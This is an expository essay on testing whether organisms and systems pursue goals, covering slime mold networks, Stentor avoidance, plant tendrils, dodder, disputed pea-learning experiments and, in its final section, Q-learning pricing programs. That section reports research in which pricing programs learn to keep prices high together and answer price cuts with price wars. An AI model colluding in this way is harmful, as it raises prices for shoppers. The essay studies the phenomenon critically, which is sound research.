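*Physarum polycephalum* is a slime mold, a giant cell that spreads out as a network of tubes and crawls about a centimeter an hour. In *Intelligence* (2000), Nakagaki, Yamada and Tóth filled a maze with pieces of the mold, which merged into one organism, and put food at two points. Within hours, the mold withdrew from the dead ends and left a single tube along the shortest route between the food sources.

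The mold did not always take the shortest route in the original maze experiment, although *Physarum Can Compute Shortest Paths* (2011) describes it as finding the shortest route in every experiment. It favored the shorter of two alternative routes that differed in length by about 22%, but it used two others, which differed by about 2%, about equally often. The mold also filled the whole maze at the start of each run, so the experiment is weak evidence of equifinality. A better test would begin with a thick tube along a longer route.

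Tero, Kobayashi and Nakagaki (2007), in *A mathematical model for adaptive transport network in path finding*, reproduce the result without anything in the mold that measures length. Rhythmic contractions push fluid through the tubes. A tube that carries a lot of fluid widens, which lets it carry more, and a tube that carries little shrinks. In the model, each tube has a length L and a conductivity D, which is how easily fluid passes through it:

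flow = D × pressure difference / L

rate of change of D = flow^μ − D

The exponent μ sets how strongly flow widens a tube. The total flow between the food sources is fixed, so more flow through one tube means less through the others.

When μ is 1, each tube grows or shrinks at a rate of (pressure difference / length) − 1. Suppose two tubes with lengths of 10 and 12 connect the food sources, and the pressure difference between their ends is 11. The short tube then grows by 10% per unit of time while the long one shrinks by about 8%. As the short tube takes over the flow, the pressure difference settles at 10. The short tube then stops growing, while the long one keeps shrinking. A head start for the long tube only delays this outcome.

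In Tero and colleagues' simulations, the model reached the shortest route from every starting point only when μ was 1. With μ above 1, it could settle on a longer route if that route's tubes started out wide enough. With μ below 1, all the alternative routes remained, although the shorter ones ended up wider. The experimental evidence on how tubes respond to flow was too rough to determine μ in a real mold. *Physarum Can Compute Shortest Paths* proves that when μ is 1, the model settles on the shortest route in any network with a single shortest route.

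The tubes may not be the whole explanation. An earlier paper on the maze, *Path finding by tube morphogenesis in an amoeboid organism* (2001), suggested that interacting rhythms inside the cell could account for the result. *Physarum-Inspired Multi-Commodity Flow Dynamics* (2020) says that the flow models capture, at best, only parts of the mold's behavior.

A short route is probably not the mold's final goal either. Tero and colleagues think a short, thick tube leaves more of the body free to cover the food and lets the two ends exchange chemical signals efficiently. When researchers lit part of the area between two food sources, the mold, which avoids light, connected them by a different route. Someone who had tested the mold only in the dark would have defined its goal too narrowly.

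### Slowing down before the cold arrives

Saigusa, Tero and colleagues (2008), in *Amoebae Anticipate Periodic Events*, let pieces of the same mold crawl along narrow lanes at 26°C and 90% humidity, and measured their progress every ten minutes. They then made the air cooler and drier (usually 23°C and 60%) for ten minutes, three times at regular intervals. The molds slowed down each time. Many slowed down again when a fourth spell would have come, even though the air stayed warm and humid.

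With spells an hour apart, 30% of the molds did this once, 20% twice, 10% three times and 40% never. Saigusa and colleagues tried intervals from 30 to 90 minutes and found a similar overall frequency at each, between 40% and 50%. That frequency is better evidence at longer intervals, which contain more readings. The slowest reading would fall at the expected time by chance roughly one time in six with the six readings in an hour, and about one time in three with the three readings in half an hour.

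The slowdowns faded after a few hours. When Saigusa and colleagues then gave the molds a single new spell, 33% to 63% slowed down again an hour later, depending on how long the researchers had waited before giving it. This happened with the one-hour interval but not with 40 or 80 minutes, so the researchers leave open whether the mold can recall a rhythm.

Their model needs only many independent chemical oscillators with different periods. Each one speeds the mold up for part of its cycle and slows it down for the rest, and a cold spell pushes all of them toward the slow part. Oscillators with a period of about an hour are near the same point in their cycle at each hourly spell. Three spells bring them into step, and afterward they keep slowing the mold down together once an hour. They then drift apart because their periods differ. After three hours, an oscillator with a 50-minute period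 is more than half a cycle ahead of one with a 60-minute period. Oscillators that share a period stay in step, so one more spell can realign the groups.

The early slowdown is good evidence that the mold anticipates the spells. Unlike a thermostat, the mold could be said to have a model of what is coming, but only in the thin sense that its oscillators keep the rhythm. Saigusa and colleagues did not measure whether the slowdown protects the mold, so its purpose is unclear, and a tester can't call it compensation without naming a variable that it protects. The spells could seriously damage molds that weighed less than 5 milligrams, so one way to find out would be to check whether small molds that slow down in time suffer less damage.

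### A cell that changes its method

*Stentor roeseli* is a trumpet-shaped single cell that anchors itself to debris in ponds and draws in food by beating tiny hairs called cilia. In the early 1900s, the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings described how it responds to repeated squirts of an irritating powder. First it bends away, then it changes the beating of its cilia, then it contracts, and finally it lets go and swims off. In 1967, two researchers who couldn't obtain the right species tried to reproduce this with a relative that tends to swim about. They failed, and biologists stopped trusting Jennings's account.

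In *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote*, Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019) repeated the experiment with the right species. Jennings's powder rarely worked, so they used pulses of tiny plastic beads in a solution that also contained the poison sodium azide. Few cells went through the whole sequence, but the order was far from random. All 44 cells that let go had contracted first, and 30 of them had also bent or changed how their cilia moved. Of the 44 cells that both contracted and showed one of those milder responses, 40 showed the milder one first.

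Changing method is stronger evidence of a goal than repeating one response. A cell that contracts a hundred times when beads hit it may only have a fixed link between touch and contraction. Bending, changing the beat of its cilia, contracting and leaving are different movements, but each can reduce the cell's contact with the beads. If the cell is avoiding the irritant, we would expect it to use another of these movements when the first one fails. An explanation by fixed links needs a separate link for each movement and some mechanism to put them in order. Leaving last also makes sense if the cell has a goal, because a cell that lets go has to give up its feeding place and find another.

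This argument requires the cell to change because the first method failed, and Dexter and colleagues' data don't establish that. Their null model assumed that either kind of response was equally likely to come first. If a cell bent ten times as readily as it contracted, bending would come first about 91% of the time, which matches the 40 out of 44 in their data, with no change of method. This difference in readiness can't fully explain the recordings, because contractions would then rarely follow one another, and the recordings contain many contractions in a row with nothing milder in between. A rising dose is harder to rule out. Dexter and colleagues acknowledge that the cells may have been reacting to sodium azide building up over several pulses, in which case a stronger stimulus may just have produced a stronger response.

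The last step, letting go, seems to need no memory of the irritation. After each contraction, about half of the remaining cells let go, however many times they had contracted before, as if each cell were tossing a fair coin. The same odds each time can produce a cell that contracts four times and then leaves, which an observer could easily interpret as growing impatience.

A tester could use pairs of cells to separate the effect of failure from the effect of dose. Whenever the first cell bends, the beads stop for both. The second cell gets the same beads at the same moments, but its own bending doesn't affect them. If failure makes Stentor change its method, the second cell should start contracting sooner than the first.

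### Does a simple mechanism refute the goal?

Jennings saw his experiments as evidence that single cells can make decisions. His opponent, the physiologist Jacques Loeb, insisted that life was merely physical chemistry. Someone on Loeb's side can argue that the receptor mechanism is enough to predict how *E. coli* will tumble, so saying that the bacterium is after food adds nothing. It can even mislead, because anyone who assumes the bacterium is after food will wrongly expect it to ignore an attractant with no food value. Bennett reasoned similarly about the chameleon's tongue.

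The opposing view is that the mechanism explains how the cell pursues its goal. *Macromolecular networks and intelligence in microorganisms* counts adaptation as an important feature of microbial "intelligence" while describing the feedback that produces it. Saigusa and colleagues likewise think their simple oscillators hint at how intelligence began. If knowing the mechanism were enough to show that a system has no goal, a thermostat would never have had one, since engineers knew its wiring before they built it, and people would lose their goals as neuroscience advanced.

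The second view is right about goals in the behavioral sense. Having such a goal means compensating for disturbances, so discovering how a system compensates can't show that it lacks the goal. Loeb's side has a better case against claims that go further, such as that a bacterium wants food or that a mold remembers the cold.

A mechanism can still rule out a particular goal if it implies that the system would fail to compensate where that goal requires it to. The receptor mechanism in *E. coli* rules out food as the bacterium's goal, but not a high concentration of attractant. If μ turned out to be 2 in real slime molds, that would rule out the shortest route as their goal, because a mold that started with a wide tube along a longer route could stay there.

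Nobody yet knows the molecular mechanism behind Stentor's sequence, though Dexter and colleagues suspect that it involves the cell's membrane and the layer just beneath it. If the mechanism turns out to be one substance that builds up during irritation and triggers a different movement at each of four levels, Bennett would expect thoughtful people to stop saying that the cell wants to get away. A tester would still need to know whether the substance stops building up once bending has worked.

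## Trying the tests on plants

A pea tendril takes most of a day to close in on a pole 12 centimeters away, so studying its path requires a record. Charles Darwin and his son Francis recorded plant movements by hand. They fixed a fine glass thread to a shoot, marked the position of its tip on a glass plate at intervals, and joined the marks with straight lines. In *The Power of Movement in Plants* (1880), they concluded that the growing parts of all plants move in rough circles or ellipses, which is called *circumnutation*. Researchers now use time-lapse cameras, but they still have to work out whether the circling plant is heading for anything.

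The easiest way to disturb a plant is to lay its pot on its side. The shoot compensates by bending until it points upward again. In 2005, the botanist Daisuke Kitazawa and others reported that morning glories without working gravity-sensing cells also failed to circle and wind normally. So, as with *E. coli*, blocking the sensing stops some of the action as well as the correction. Finding a pole or a host plant is a harder case because the plant has to sense something at a distance.

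### Pea tendrils and poles

Guerra, Peressotti and colleagues (2019), in *Flexible control of movement in plants*, asked whether a pea plant adjusts its approach to a support before touching it. They grew each plant in its own chamber. Some plants had a thin pole (1.2 centimeters across) or a thick one (3 centimeters) 12 centimeters in front of their first leaf. Others had no pole, or only a photograph of one on the chamber wall. Two cameras took a picture every three minutes, and software reconstructed the three-dimensional paths of the tendril tips. The table gives the median for each group.

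| | Thin pole | Thick pole | No pole | Photo of thin pole | Photo of thick pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed (mm per minute) | 1.90 | 1.21 | 0.88 | 1.01 | 1.10 |
| Top speed (mm per minute) | 12.1 | 6.7 | 5.2 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Widest gap between tips (mm) | 45.6 | 37.4 | 52.1 | 55.0 | 57.0 |
| When the gap was widest (% of recording) | 89% | 80% | 33% | 83% | 82% |

Guerra and colleagues conclude that the plants sense a pole's thickness and plan their movement to suit it. The plants without a pole are their null model, but the comparison isn't fair on timing. Recordings with a pole ended when the tendrils began to coil round it, while those without one continued until the plant fell over, so the same movement comes proportionally later in a recording with a pole. The plants with photographs also had nothing to grasp, yet their widest gap came at about the same point as in the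 plants with real poles.

Comparing thin with thick poles avoids this problem, because both kinds of recording ended at the pole. The pea tendrils moved faster and opened wider for thin poles, whereas people and monkeys open their hands more slowly and less widely for thin objects. Guerra and colleagues suggest that a thick pole takes more energy to grip, so the plant saves energy while approaching it. They offer this explanation after describing the result, but they used one-tailed tests, which are appropriate only if the researcher has predicted the direction of the difference. Two-tailed tests would roughly double the p-values, and two of the five differences would no longer be significant at the usual 5% level.

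Later work from the same laboratory found a smaller effect of thickness but makes it more believable. In *Kinematic Evidence of Root-to-Shoot Signaling for the Coding of Support Thickness*, tendrils reached top speeds of 14 millimeters a minute with thin poles and 12 with thick ones. The approach took 1,145 minutes with a thin pole and 1,638 with a thick one. The longer approach to thick poles counts against one rival explanation, that a thick pole is just a bigger target, because a tendril circling blindly should hit a bigger target sooner.

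The experiment doesn't directly test any of the three properties. The pole always stood in the same place, so the experiment didn't test equifinality, and nobody moved the pole during the plant's approach, which would have tested persistence. To show compensation, Guerra and colleagues would have needed evidence that the slower approach makes up for some disadvantage of thick poles, for example by giving the plant a firmer grip. Without that evidence, the thick pole may only have slowed the plant's growth, perhaps by changing the light around it.

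An older observation by Darwin, which Guerra and colleagues mention, is better evidence of persistence. A climbing plant that meets a smooth glass rod winds round it at first, then unwinds and goes on circling until it finds something else. By contrast, *Can Plants Move Like Animals?* relies on the Darwins' observation that tendrils take the shape of whatever they touch, and infers that tendrils plan their movements. Since a wet towel thrown over a rail also takes the rail's shape, this observation alone doesn't show planning.

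### How film makes circling look like searching

If someone takes a picture every three minutes and plays the pictures back at 24 frames a second, each second of film covers 72 minutes. A 1,145-minute approach takes 16 seconds to watch. A tendril that circles once every 90 minutes completes a circle in a little over a second, which is close to the pace of human movement, where people most readily see intention.

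Suppose this tendril senses nothing. It circles at a steady rate, and its reach slowly increases as the shoot grows. It will touch a pole in any direction within one turn of being able to reach it. Vines planted north, south, east and west of a pole will all find it, and on film each will seem to feel about before catching hold. The success rate is 100%, but the rate expected by chance is also 100%, so reaching the pole is no evidence of a goal. The persistence score had the same problem with the opposite corner of a grid.

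Ending the film at the moment of contact adds to the impression, because the last half turn then looks like a lunge at the pole. A tester can check this with films of plants that had no pole by drawing an imaginary pole on each film, cutting the film when a tendril first reaches it, and measuring how directly the tendril seemed to approach. Approaches to real poles are evidence of aiming only if they are more direct than these.

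The film also leaves out fast movements. At 12 millimeters a minute, a tendril covers 36 millimeters between pictures, almost a third of the distance to the pole. Taking pictures more often is easy, but the plant needs darkness at night and visible light can steer it, so Guerra and colleagues used cameras that also work in infrared.

*Ascent and Attachment in Pea Plants* (Guerra, Bruno and colleagues, 2024) interprets the circling of successive leaves as trial and error, and suggests that each leaf gathers information that guides the final movement toward the support. But later leaves grow on a longer shoot, which can reach more of the surroundings whether or not the plant has learned anything. Moving the support just before the last leaf opens would help separate the two explanations. If information from earlier leaves guides the last leaf, that leaf should at first head for the support's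 old position.

Circling may still be useful to the plant. In *Associative learning in plants* (2021), Fatima Cvrčková and a colleague describe the plant biologist Anthony Trewavas's idea that a shoot able to sense only brightness could compare the light at different points of its circle and grow toward the brightest side. *E. coli* does something similar when it compares concentrations over time. The circling would then be automatic, and the evidence of a goal would be in how the center of the circle moves.

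### Dodder seedlings and the smell of tomato

Runyon, Mescher and De Moraes (2006), in *Volatile Chemical Cues Guide Host Location and Host Selection by Parasitic Plants*, used a stronger set of controls. Dodder is a parasitic plant that can hardly photosynthesize. Its seedling stores only enough energy to grow a few centimeters, so it must attach to another plant within days. Runyon and colleagues put the base of each seedling in a vial of water at the center of a paper disc, placed a target near the edge, and traced the seedling's growth for four days. They tested 30 seedlings with each target.

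| Target | Grew into the half with the target | Grew into the other half |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato plant, 10 days old | 23 | 7 |
| Tomato plant, 20 days old | 24 | 6 |
| Pot of moist soil | 14 | 16 |
| Artificial tomato plant | 12 | 18 |
| Vial of red water | 14 | 16 |
| Vial of green water | 12 | 18 |
| Tomato plants behind a bent pipe | 23 | 7 |
| Extracted tomato odor behind a bent pipe | 22 | 8 |

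The null model is that a seedling is equally likely to grow into either half of the disc. The results for the four targets without a tomato plant or its odor support this model. Half the seedlings grew into the quarter of the disc nearest the older tomato plant, twice the share expected by chance. Each seedling provides only one data point, unlike each tracked bacterium.

The pipes were black and had a right-angle bend, which let the odor through but blocked most of the light. Using an extract in place of the living plant then removed every other cue. The extract's odor was weaker than that of the living plants, but it attracted nearly as many seedlings.

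The odor experiments also help to identify the goal. The tomato extract, like a worthless attractant for *E. coli*, offers the seedling nothing it can use, so a tester would conclude that the seedling's goal is to reach certain odors and that finding a host is the function. The wheat results support this conclusion, because seedlings offered only wheat tended to grow toward it even though dodder can't survive on it. Given a choice between living tomato and wheat plants, about 20 of 23 seedlings chose tomato, going by the reported statistics. One compound in wheat's odor seemed to repel them, which may explain the preference.

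The evidence about wheat alone is less reliable. With 30 seedlings, the result just missed statistical significance, so Runyon and colleagues tested a few more and it became significant. They did the same for one tomato compound and for the repellent one. Extending an experiment because its result was nearly significant makes a false positive more likely, and the usual p-value doesn't account for that. The main results with tomato don't depend on these extended experiments.

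Runyon and colleagues tested whether seedlings head for a target. This is only part of equifinality, because every seedling started at the same distance from the target. They didn't test persistence or compensation. A seedling that turned toward the tomato on the first day and then grew in a straight line without sensing it again would count as a success. Moving the tomato to the other side on the second day would show whether the seedling keeps correcting its course. This would take many seedlings, because each one has time for perhaps one correction before its energy runs out.

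### Can a plant learn where the light will be?

Kenton and colleagues' test requires a system to adapt when its actions have new effects. A plant that can't learn could pass only if we counted evolution as part of the system. Claims that plants learn therefore matter to stricter accounts of goals, although ordinary compensation doesn't require learning.

The ecologist Monica Gagliano and others claimed in 2014 that *Mimosa pudica*, a plant that folds its leaves when touched or shaken, can learn. They repeatedly dropped potted plants about 15 centimeters. The leaves folded at first but soon stayed open, and they still ignored the drop about a month later. They did fold when the researchers shook the plants, so they weren't completely exhausted. *Plants have two minds as we do* accepts this as proof of long-term memory. But shaking may have been the stronger stimulus, and a partly exhausted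 leaf could respond to that alone. Psychologists, who studied learning in *Mimosa* in the 1960s and 1970s (Abramson and Chicas-Mosier, *Learning in Plants*, 2016), have a stricter control. The tester shakes the plant and then drops it again. If the leaves now fold at the drop, tiredness can't explain why they had stopped.

Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Learning by Association in Plants*, tried to train peas the way Pavlov trained dogs. Each seedling grew in the dark inside a Y-shaped pipe. Three times a day for three days, a fan blew from one arm for 90 minutes, and 60 minutes after it started, a blue light came on for an hour. The light was always in the same arm as the fan for some seedlings and in the opposite arm for others. The fan and light changed arms between sessions, so only the fan predicted where the light would be.

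On the fourth day, when the seedlings were about to reach the fork, Gagliano and colleagues gave 26 of them the fan without the light, placed so that it predicted light in the arm that had *not* been lit last. Another 19 seedlings were left undisturbed in the dark, and all of them grew into the arm that had been lit last. Among the seedlings that got the fan, 62% of the first group and 69% of the second grew into the arm where it predicted light.

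Using two groups was a good idea, because a simple attraction to moving air would have drawn both toward the fan. The tested seedlings also differed significantly from the undisturbed ones, all of which grew toward the last light, but they could have done so merely because the fan disrupted that growth and left them to choose an arm at random. The right null model for this possibility is a coin toss. Of the 26 seedlings, 17 made the predicted choice, and coin tosses would produce at least that many about 8% of the time. Adding the 18 seedlings tested in daytime in a second experiment brings the total to 28 of 44 and the probability to about 5%, which is suggestive but much weaker evidence than the published comparison.

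Gagliano and colleagues checked that seedlings with lights in both arms ignored the fan. This rules out a preference for the fan, but the fan could still interfere with the effect of an earlier light.

Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, repeated the experiment with 203 scored seedlings in the main groups, compared with 45 in the original. Trained seedlings that got the fan did not differ significantly from those left undisturbed. Markel also exposed some seedlings to the fan after training them with light alone, to see whether the fan disrupts their growth. This control was uninformative because even without a fan, the seedlings grew toward the last light only slightly more often than chance.

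Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020) focused on this weak response in their reply, *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*. Pavlov's method requires a stimulus that reliably produces a response before training, as food makes a dog salivate. If light didn't reliably steer Markel's peas, the plants had nothing to associate with the fan. Gagliano and colleagues suspect that light leaked between Markel's mazes, which stood close together in a small cabinet.

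Markel (2020), in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'*, accepted that the weak response made learning harder to detect and that the close spacing let in more stray light. But he argued that the light inside each maze far outweighed the stray light, and that the original result was the surprising one. Most experiments on growth toward light use at least three hours of light from one side. In the original experiment, one hour of light from a steep angle supposedly determined where every seedling would grow many hours later, despite earlier light from the other side and the seedling's own circling.

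Markel's experiment can't show that peas are unable to learn, because it didn't reproduce the response that the training depends on. But it casts doubt on that response, and on the method of inferring what a circling shoot did all day from its position the next morning. Cvrčková and her colleague note other differences between the two experiments, including the variety of pea and the color of the lamps under which the seedlings first grew. They add that if the learning appears only under such particular conditions, its importance to plants is questionable.

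Later attempts haven't settled the matter. Aditya Ponkshe, Paco Calvo and two colleagues tried to repeat the experiment. Their paper, *A case study of learning in plants* (2023), lists 11 problems that any replication has to solve. Calvo's laboratory at the University of Murcia argues that the opaque mazes make it impossible to accept or reject the claim. It has planned a preregistered replication with time-lapse cameras and seeds from Gagliano, but its project description reports no result. The FORRT replication database's entry for *Learning by Association in Plants* lists only Markel's attempt.

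*Short-term transcriptional memory and association-forming ability of tomato plants* reports that tomatoes associated ultrasound with drought after a single training session. The study measured gene activity, so it doesn't show whether the plants would act on the association.

In *Can Mimosa pudica Plants Enumerate Light Exposure Events?*, Vishton and Bartosh (2025) repeatedly gave *Mimosa* plants two days with light followed by one without. Over about 15 days, the plants came to move more in the hours before the light was due than in the same hours of a dark day. An internal three-day clock could have produced this rhythm, so they also changed the length of the days. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists discover plants can count and may be smarter than we thought*, the pattern persisted when days lasted 20 hours or varied randomly between 12 and 24 hours, but not when they were shorter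 or longer.

Vishton thinks the simplest explanation is that the plants track the number of light periods. Alternatively, something might build up in the light and reduce movement after two lit days in a row. A buildup wouldn't by itself explain why the pattern took two weeks to appear, but a tester could check for one by making the light brighter on the first day and leaving it off on the second. As with the slime mold that slowed down before cold spells, the movement looks like anticipation, but nobody has shown what variable it protects.

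### Minds and fixed reactions

Trewavas argued in 2003 that plants are intelligent because they vary their growth to suit their circumstances. The philosophers Miguel Segundo-Ortin and Paco Calvo have since argued that some plant behavior is too flexible and anticipatory to be a mere reaction. Many plant scientists disagree. Henry reports in *Can Plants Learn to Associate Stimuli with Reward?* that 36 of them signed a letter in 2007 dismissing the new field of "plant neurobiology".

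Arguments against plant consciousness don't count against goals in the behavioral sense, since a shoot can right itself whether or not it feels anything. The botanist Lincoln Taiz, one of the best-known defenders of the objection that plants have no minds, coauthored Mallatt, Blatt and colleagues' *Debunking a myth* (2021), which argues that plants aren't conscious. The paper also gives good reason for caution about plant learning, citing a review of mostly older experiments in which some results were positive but nobody had replicated any of them.

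Another objection is that growth responses are fixed reactions, like the knee-jerk reflex, and so aren't the pursuit of a goal. For example, light on one side of a shoot makes the shaded side grow faster, which bends the shoot toward the light. This objection is relevant to the behavioral tests, but a fixed reaction can still be negative feedback. A shoot laid on its side shows such feedback because it bends less as it approaches the vertical, whereas a touched *Mimosa* leaf completes its fold once triggered. It is not yet known whether dodder corrects its growth toward a tomato plant in this way, but moving the tomato would test it.

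The biologist Richard Firn raised a third difficulty in 2004, that a plant isn't an individual in the way an animal is, because its parts respond separately to local conditions. A tester can deal with this by treating a single shoot as the system. The conclusion then applies only to that shoot, and a claim about the whole plant needs evidence that its parts work together.

*Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution* suggests that the dispute is mostly about how to interpret the evidence rather than the evidence itself. That is true of dodder, since both sides accept that it responds to odor, but not of the trained peas. People's general views seem to shape their verdicts more than the particular case does. In a survey reported in *Understanding interdisciplinary perspectives of plant intelligence*, 64% of respondents gave the same verdict on every example of plant behavior, and only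 two respondents could tell the true examples of plant intelligence from the false ones.

### Designing a better test

Someone with strong views about plants shouldn't score an ambiguous tendril. In the original pea experiment, one person called out which arm a seedling had entered, and the person who set up the test wrote it down. Markel went further by removing the fans and lights, shuffling the mazes and leaving the room while an outsider scored them. If the plants are filmed, software can hide the pole before anyone marks the tendrils.

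To test persistence in peas, a tester could move the pole a quarter of the way round the plant while a tendril is approaching it. Lifting the pole also shakes the soil and stirs the air, so half of the handled plants, chosen at random, should get a sham move in which the tester lifts the pole and puts it back. The tester should leave a third group undisturbed to see whether handling changes the circling. The tester can also use films of the sham group as a null model, by marking where the pole would have been moved and counting how often a tendril reaches that spot anyway.

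Preregistration means publishing the plan before collecting the data. For plants, the plan should fix the main measure, since a film yields dozens. In *Asymmetrical distribution of supports affect pea plants movement and shape*, for example, uneven spacing of the supports changed the tendrils' speed but not how many times they circled or changed direction. A researcher who chose the main measure after seeing these results could conclude either that spacing affected movement or that it didn't.

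The plan should also set the number of plants and the rules for excluding them. If trained peas choose the predicted arm 65% of the time, a tester needs about 85 scored seedlings for an 80% chance of distinguishing their choices from coin tosses. Markel excluded about 40% of his seedlings, mostly because they reached the fork too early or too late. At that rate, the tester should start with about 140.

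## Testing AI systems that act faster than people can follow

A pricing program can make thousands of corrections in a second, and its owner can stop it, copy it and restart it from any saved point. Economists have used this speed and control to study why pricing programs sometimes learn to keep prices high together, and their experiments include many of the checks that a tester of fast AI systems needs.

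### Two programs that learn to keep prices high

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates a market with two shops, each run by its own program. An item costs either shop 1 unit of money. If each shop maximized only its current profit, both would charge about 1.47, the competitive price. If one owner ran both shops, the most profitable price would be about 1.93. In each period, each program chooses one of 15 prices at the same time as the other, then receives the other's price and its own profit. The programs can't communicate, and they start without information about how shoppers respond to prices.

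The programs learn by a method called Q-learning. Each one keeps a table with a row for every pair of prices the shops could have charged in the last period (15 × 15, or 225) and a column for every price it could charge now. Each of the 3,375 entries estimates how much profit, now and later, that price will bring in that situation. After each period, the program updates only the entry it has just used:

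new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate for the next period)

The learning rate α is the weight given to new experience, and δ is the value of next period's profit relative to the same profit today. In the main experiment, α was 0.15 and δ was 0.95. Suppose the old estimate is 5, the program earns 0.3, and the best estimate in its new situation is 6. The new estimate is then 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 0.95 × 6), or 5.15.

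At first the programs explore by choosing prices at random. They do this less and less often, and otherwise choose the price with the highest estimate. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions and stopped each one when neither program's preferred choices had changed for 100,000 periods. On average, the programs ended up with 85% of the extra profit a single owner could have made.

High prices alone are weak evidence that the programs are pursuing high prices, since each may simply have failed to discover that undercutting its rival pays. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single period and then let both carry on as they had learned. These are the average results for sessions in which both programs had settled on 1.78:

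| | Before | Forced cut | Next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program forced to make a small cut | 1.78 | 1.74 | 1.55 |
| Its rival | 1.78 | 1.78 | 1.54 |
| Program forced to make a large cut | 1.78 | 1.43 | 1.56 |
| Its rival | 1.78 | 1.78 | 1.54 |

Prices then climbed back gradually, usually within five to seven periods. The program that made the cut typically lost 3% to 4% of its total discounted profit because of the price war. More than 95% of forced cuts across all sessions were unprofitable.

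After the small cut, both prices fell much further than the experimenters had pushed them. Calvano and colleagues argue that this would be hard to explain if the programs were returning mechanically to a resting point, but that it makes sense as punishment. The further fall does rule out something like a marble in a bowl, which never starts by rolling uphill, but not a fixed rule such as "charge 1.54 unless both shops charged 1.78 last time." A tester who recorded only one period after the cut would wrongly conclude that the feedback was positive.

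The programs also showed equifinality. In 92% of sessions, they returned to their usual prices from all 225 possible starting points. In the session that Calvano and colleagues mapped in detail, the programs first dropped to low prices and then raised them, a detour that would have lowered their persistence score.

The usual prices were specific to each pair of programs that had trained together. Different sessions settled on different prices, and when Calvano and colleagues matched trained programs with new partners, the extra profit fell from 85% to about 20%. Most of the lost profit then returned in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

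Like the household that adjusted its thermostat after expensive winters, this system has two feedback loops. The fast loop only returns the trained programs to the prices they have settled on, which takes five to seven periods after a price cut. The slow loop is learning, which adjusts the programs toward higher profit and took an average of 850,000 periods in one typical setting. If a period lasts a millisecond, recovery takes a few milliseconds and learning takes 14 minutes. If a period lasts five minutes, recovery takes about half an hour and learning takes about eight years.

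### Is the price war a punishment?

*On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes* (Epivent and Lambin, 2024) reports that aggressive price wars also follow price rises. This shouldn't happen if the price war serves to deter undercutting, since a shop that raises its price sends customers to its rival. The paper also finds that programs may settle on outcomes worse than ordinary competition and penalize any departure from them.

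Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, reply that the high prices still count as genuine collusion, because some textbook strategies for collusion also punish price rises. They admit it is puzzling that programs learn this by trial and error.

A simple rule called *win-stay, lose-shift* could explain it. When there are only two prices, a program following this rule charges the high price if both shops charged the same price last time and the low price if they didn't. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) reports that the most successful Q-learning programs in its simplified market learned this rule. If programs with 15 prices learn something similar, any mismatch between the shops' prices will start a price war, whether a shop has cut its price or raised it.

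den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, show that a price war can look like a punishment even when nothing deters one of the programs from undercutting. In their example, both programs normally charge a high price. Program A charges the low price only if it undercut B in the last period. Program B charges it only if A undercut B. If an experimenter forces A to cut its price, both charge the low price in the next period and the high price after that. A earns 0.59 over the first two periods instead of 0.68, so the cut seems to have earned it a punishment.

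But A never responds when B undercuts it. B could earn 9% more by charging the low price forever, but it has merely failed to learn this. Forcing B to cut its price would expose the failure, because A would keep its price high. A tester should therefore disturb each program in turn.

Such pairs can't have been common among the original programs. Calvano and colleagues calculated how much profit each program lost by not giving the best reply to its rival's strategy. The average loss was only 0.2%, whereas B loses about 8%. But when den Boer and colleagues simulated a two-price version, 53% of pairs settled on strategies that were not best replies to each other. Both shops still charged the high price about 75% of the time across all the sessions, so some of the high prices came from incomplete learning. Lambin goes further in a conference abstract, arguing that learning at the same time causes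 the high prices and that the apparent rewards and punishments are spurious.

In the 2023 reply, Calvano and colleagues provided a useful null model by training programs that had no memory of past prices and so couldn't punish a rival for cutting its price. Each item cost the seller 1, and shoppers would pay up to 2. When the programs explored at random, as the original ones had, they settled on a price of about 1.07. When they instead began with inflated estimates of what each price would earn, they tried each one until it earned less than estimated, and they settled on much higher prices. Forced price cuts distinguished these programs from ones that punish rivals, because the programs without memory did not respond with a price war.

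Removing a pricing program's memory blocks its sensing, as in the sixth step of Powers's test. The tester has to remove the program's memory of its own prices as well as its rival's, because *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) shows that programs can learn to punish themselves for cutting prices without observing what their rivals do.

The competing explanations make different predictions:

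| Explanation | A shop cuts its price | A shop raises its price | Programs train without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each program deters price cuts | Price war, then return | No price war | Competitive prices |
| Each program follows a rule like win-stay, lose-shift | Price war, then return | Price war, then return | Competitive prices |
| Neither has learned that undercutting pays | No response | No response | High prices possible |
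| Observed | Price war, then return | Price war | Near cost with random exploration, higher with inflated estimates |

The rule resembling win-stay, lose-shift fits best, although it also deters price cuts in practice. The best-supported candidate goal for the trained programs is therefore the pair of prices they have settled on. Profit is a better candidate for the learning process, but a weak one on the timescale that matters to the shop. With δ at 0.95, a shop's earnings after the first 165 periods add less than 0.1% to the total it is supposed to maximize, and den Boer and colleagues point out that the programs choose almost entirely at random during those first 165 periods. The journal version of *Artificial Collusion* concludes that Q-learning can learn to collude only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective. A shop could avoid some of the delay by training its program in a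 simulation first, but the experiment with new partners suggests that much of what the program learned would not carry over.

### Patterns that no single program is aiming at

Two programs can keep prices high even if neither aims to, and larger groups can also produce collective patterns. Suppose a share price falls by 1% and recovers within half a second. One program may have pushed the price down to buy cheaply. Or a hundred programs may each sell a few shares whenever the price drops, with each sale triggering more until the price is low enough to attract buyers. The price chart could look the same in both cases.

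If the tester can rerun that half second in a simulated market, adding a buyer who absorbs the early sales and keeps the price from falling will help separate the two explanations. A program that was trying to push the price down should sell more shares or try another method. The hundred programs should sell fewer, because each was only reacting to the fall.

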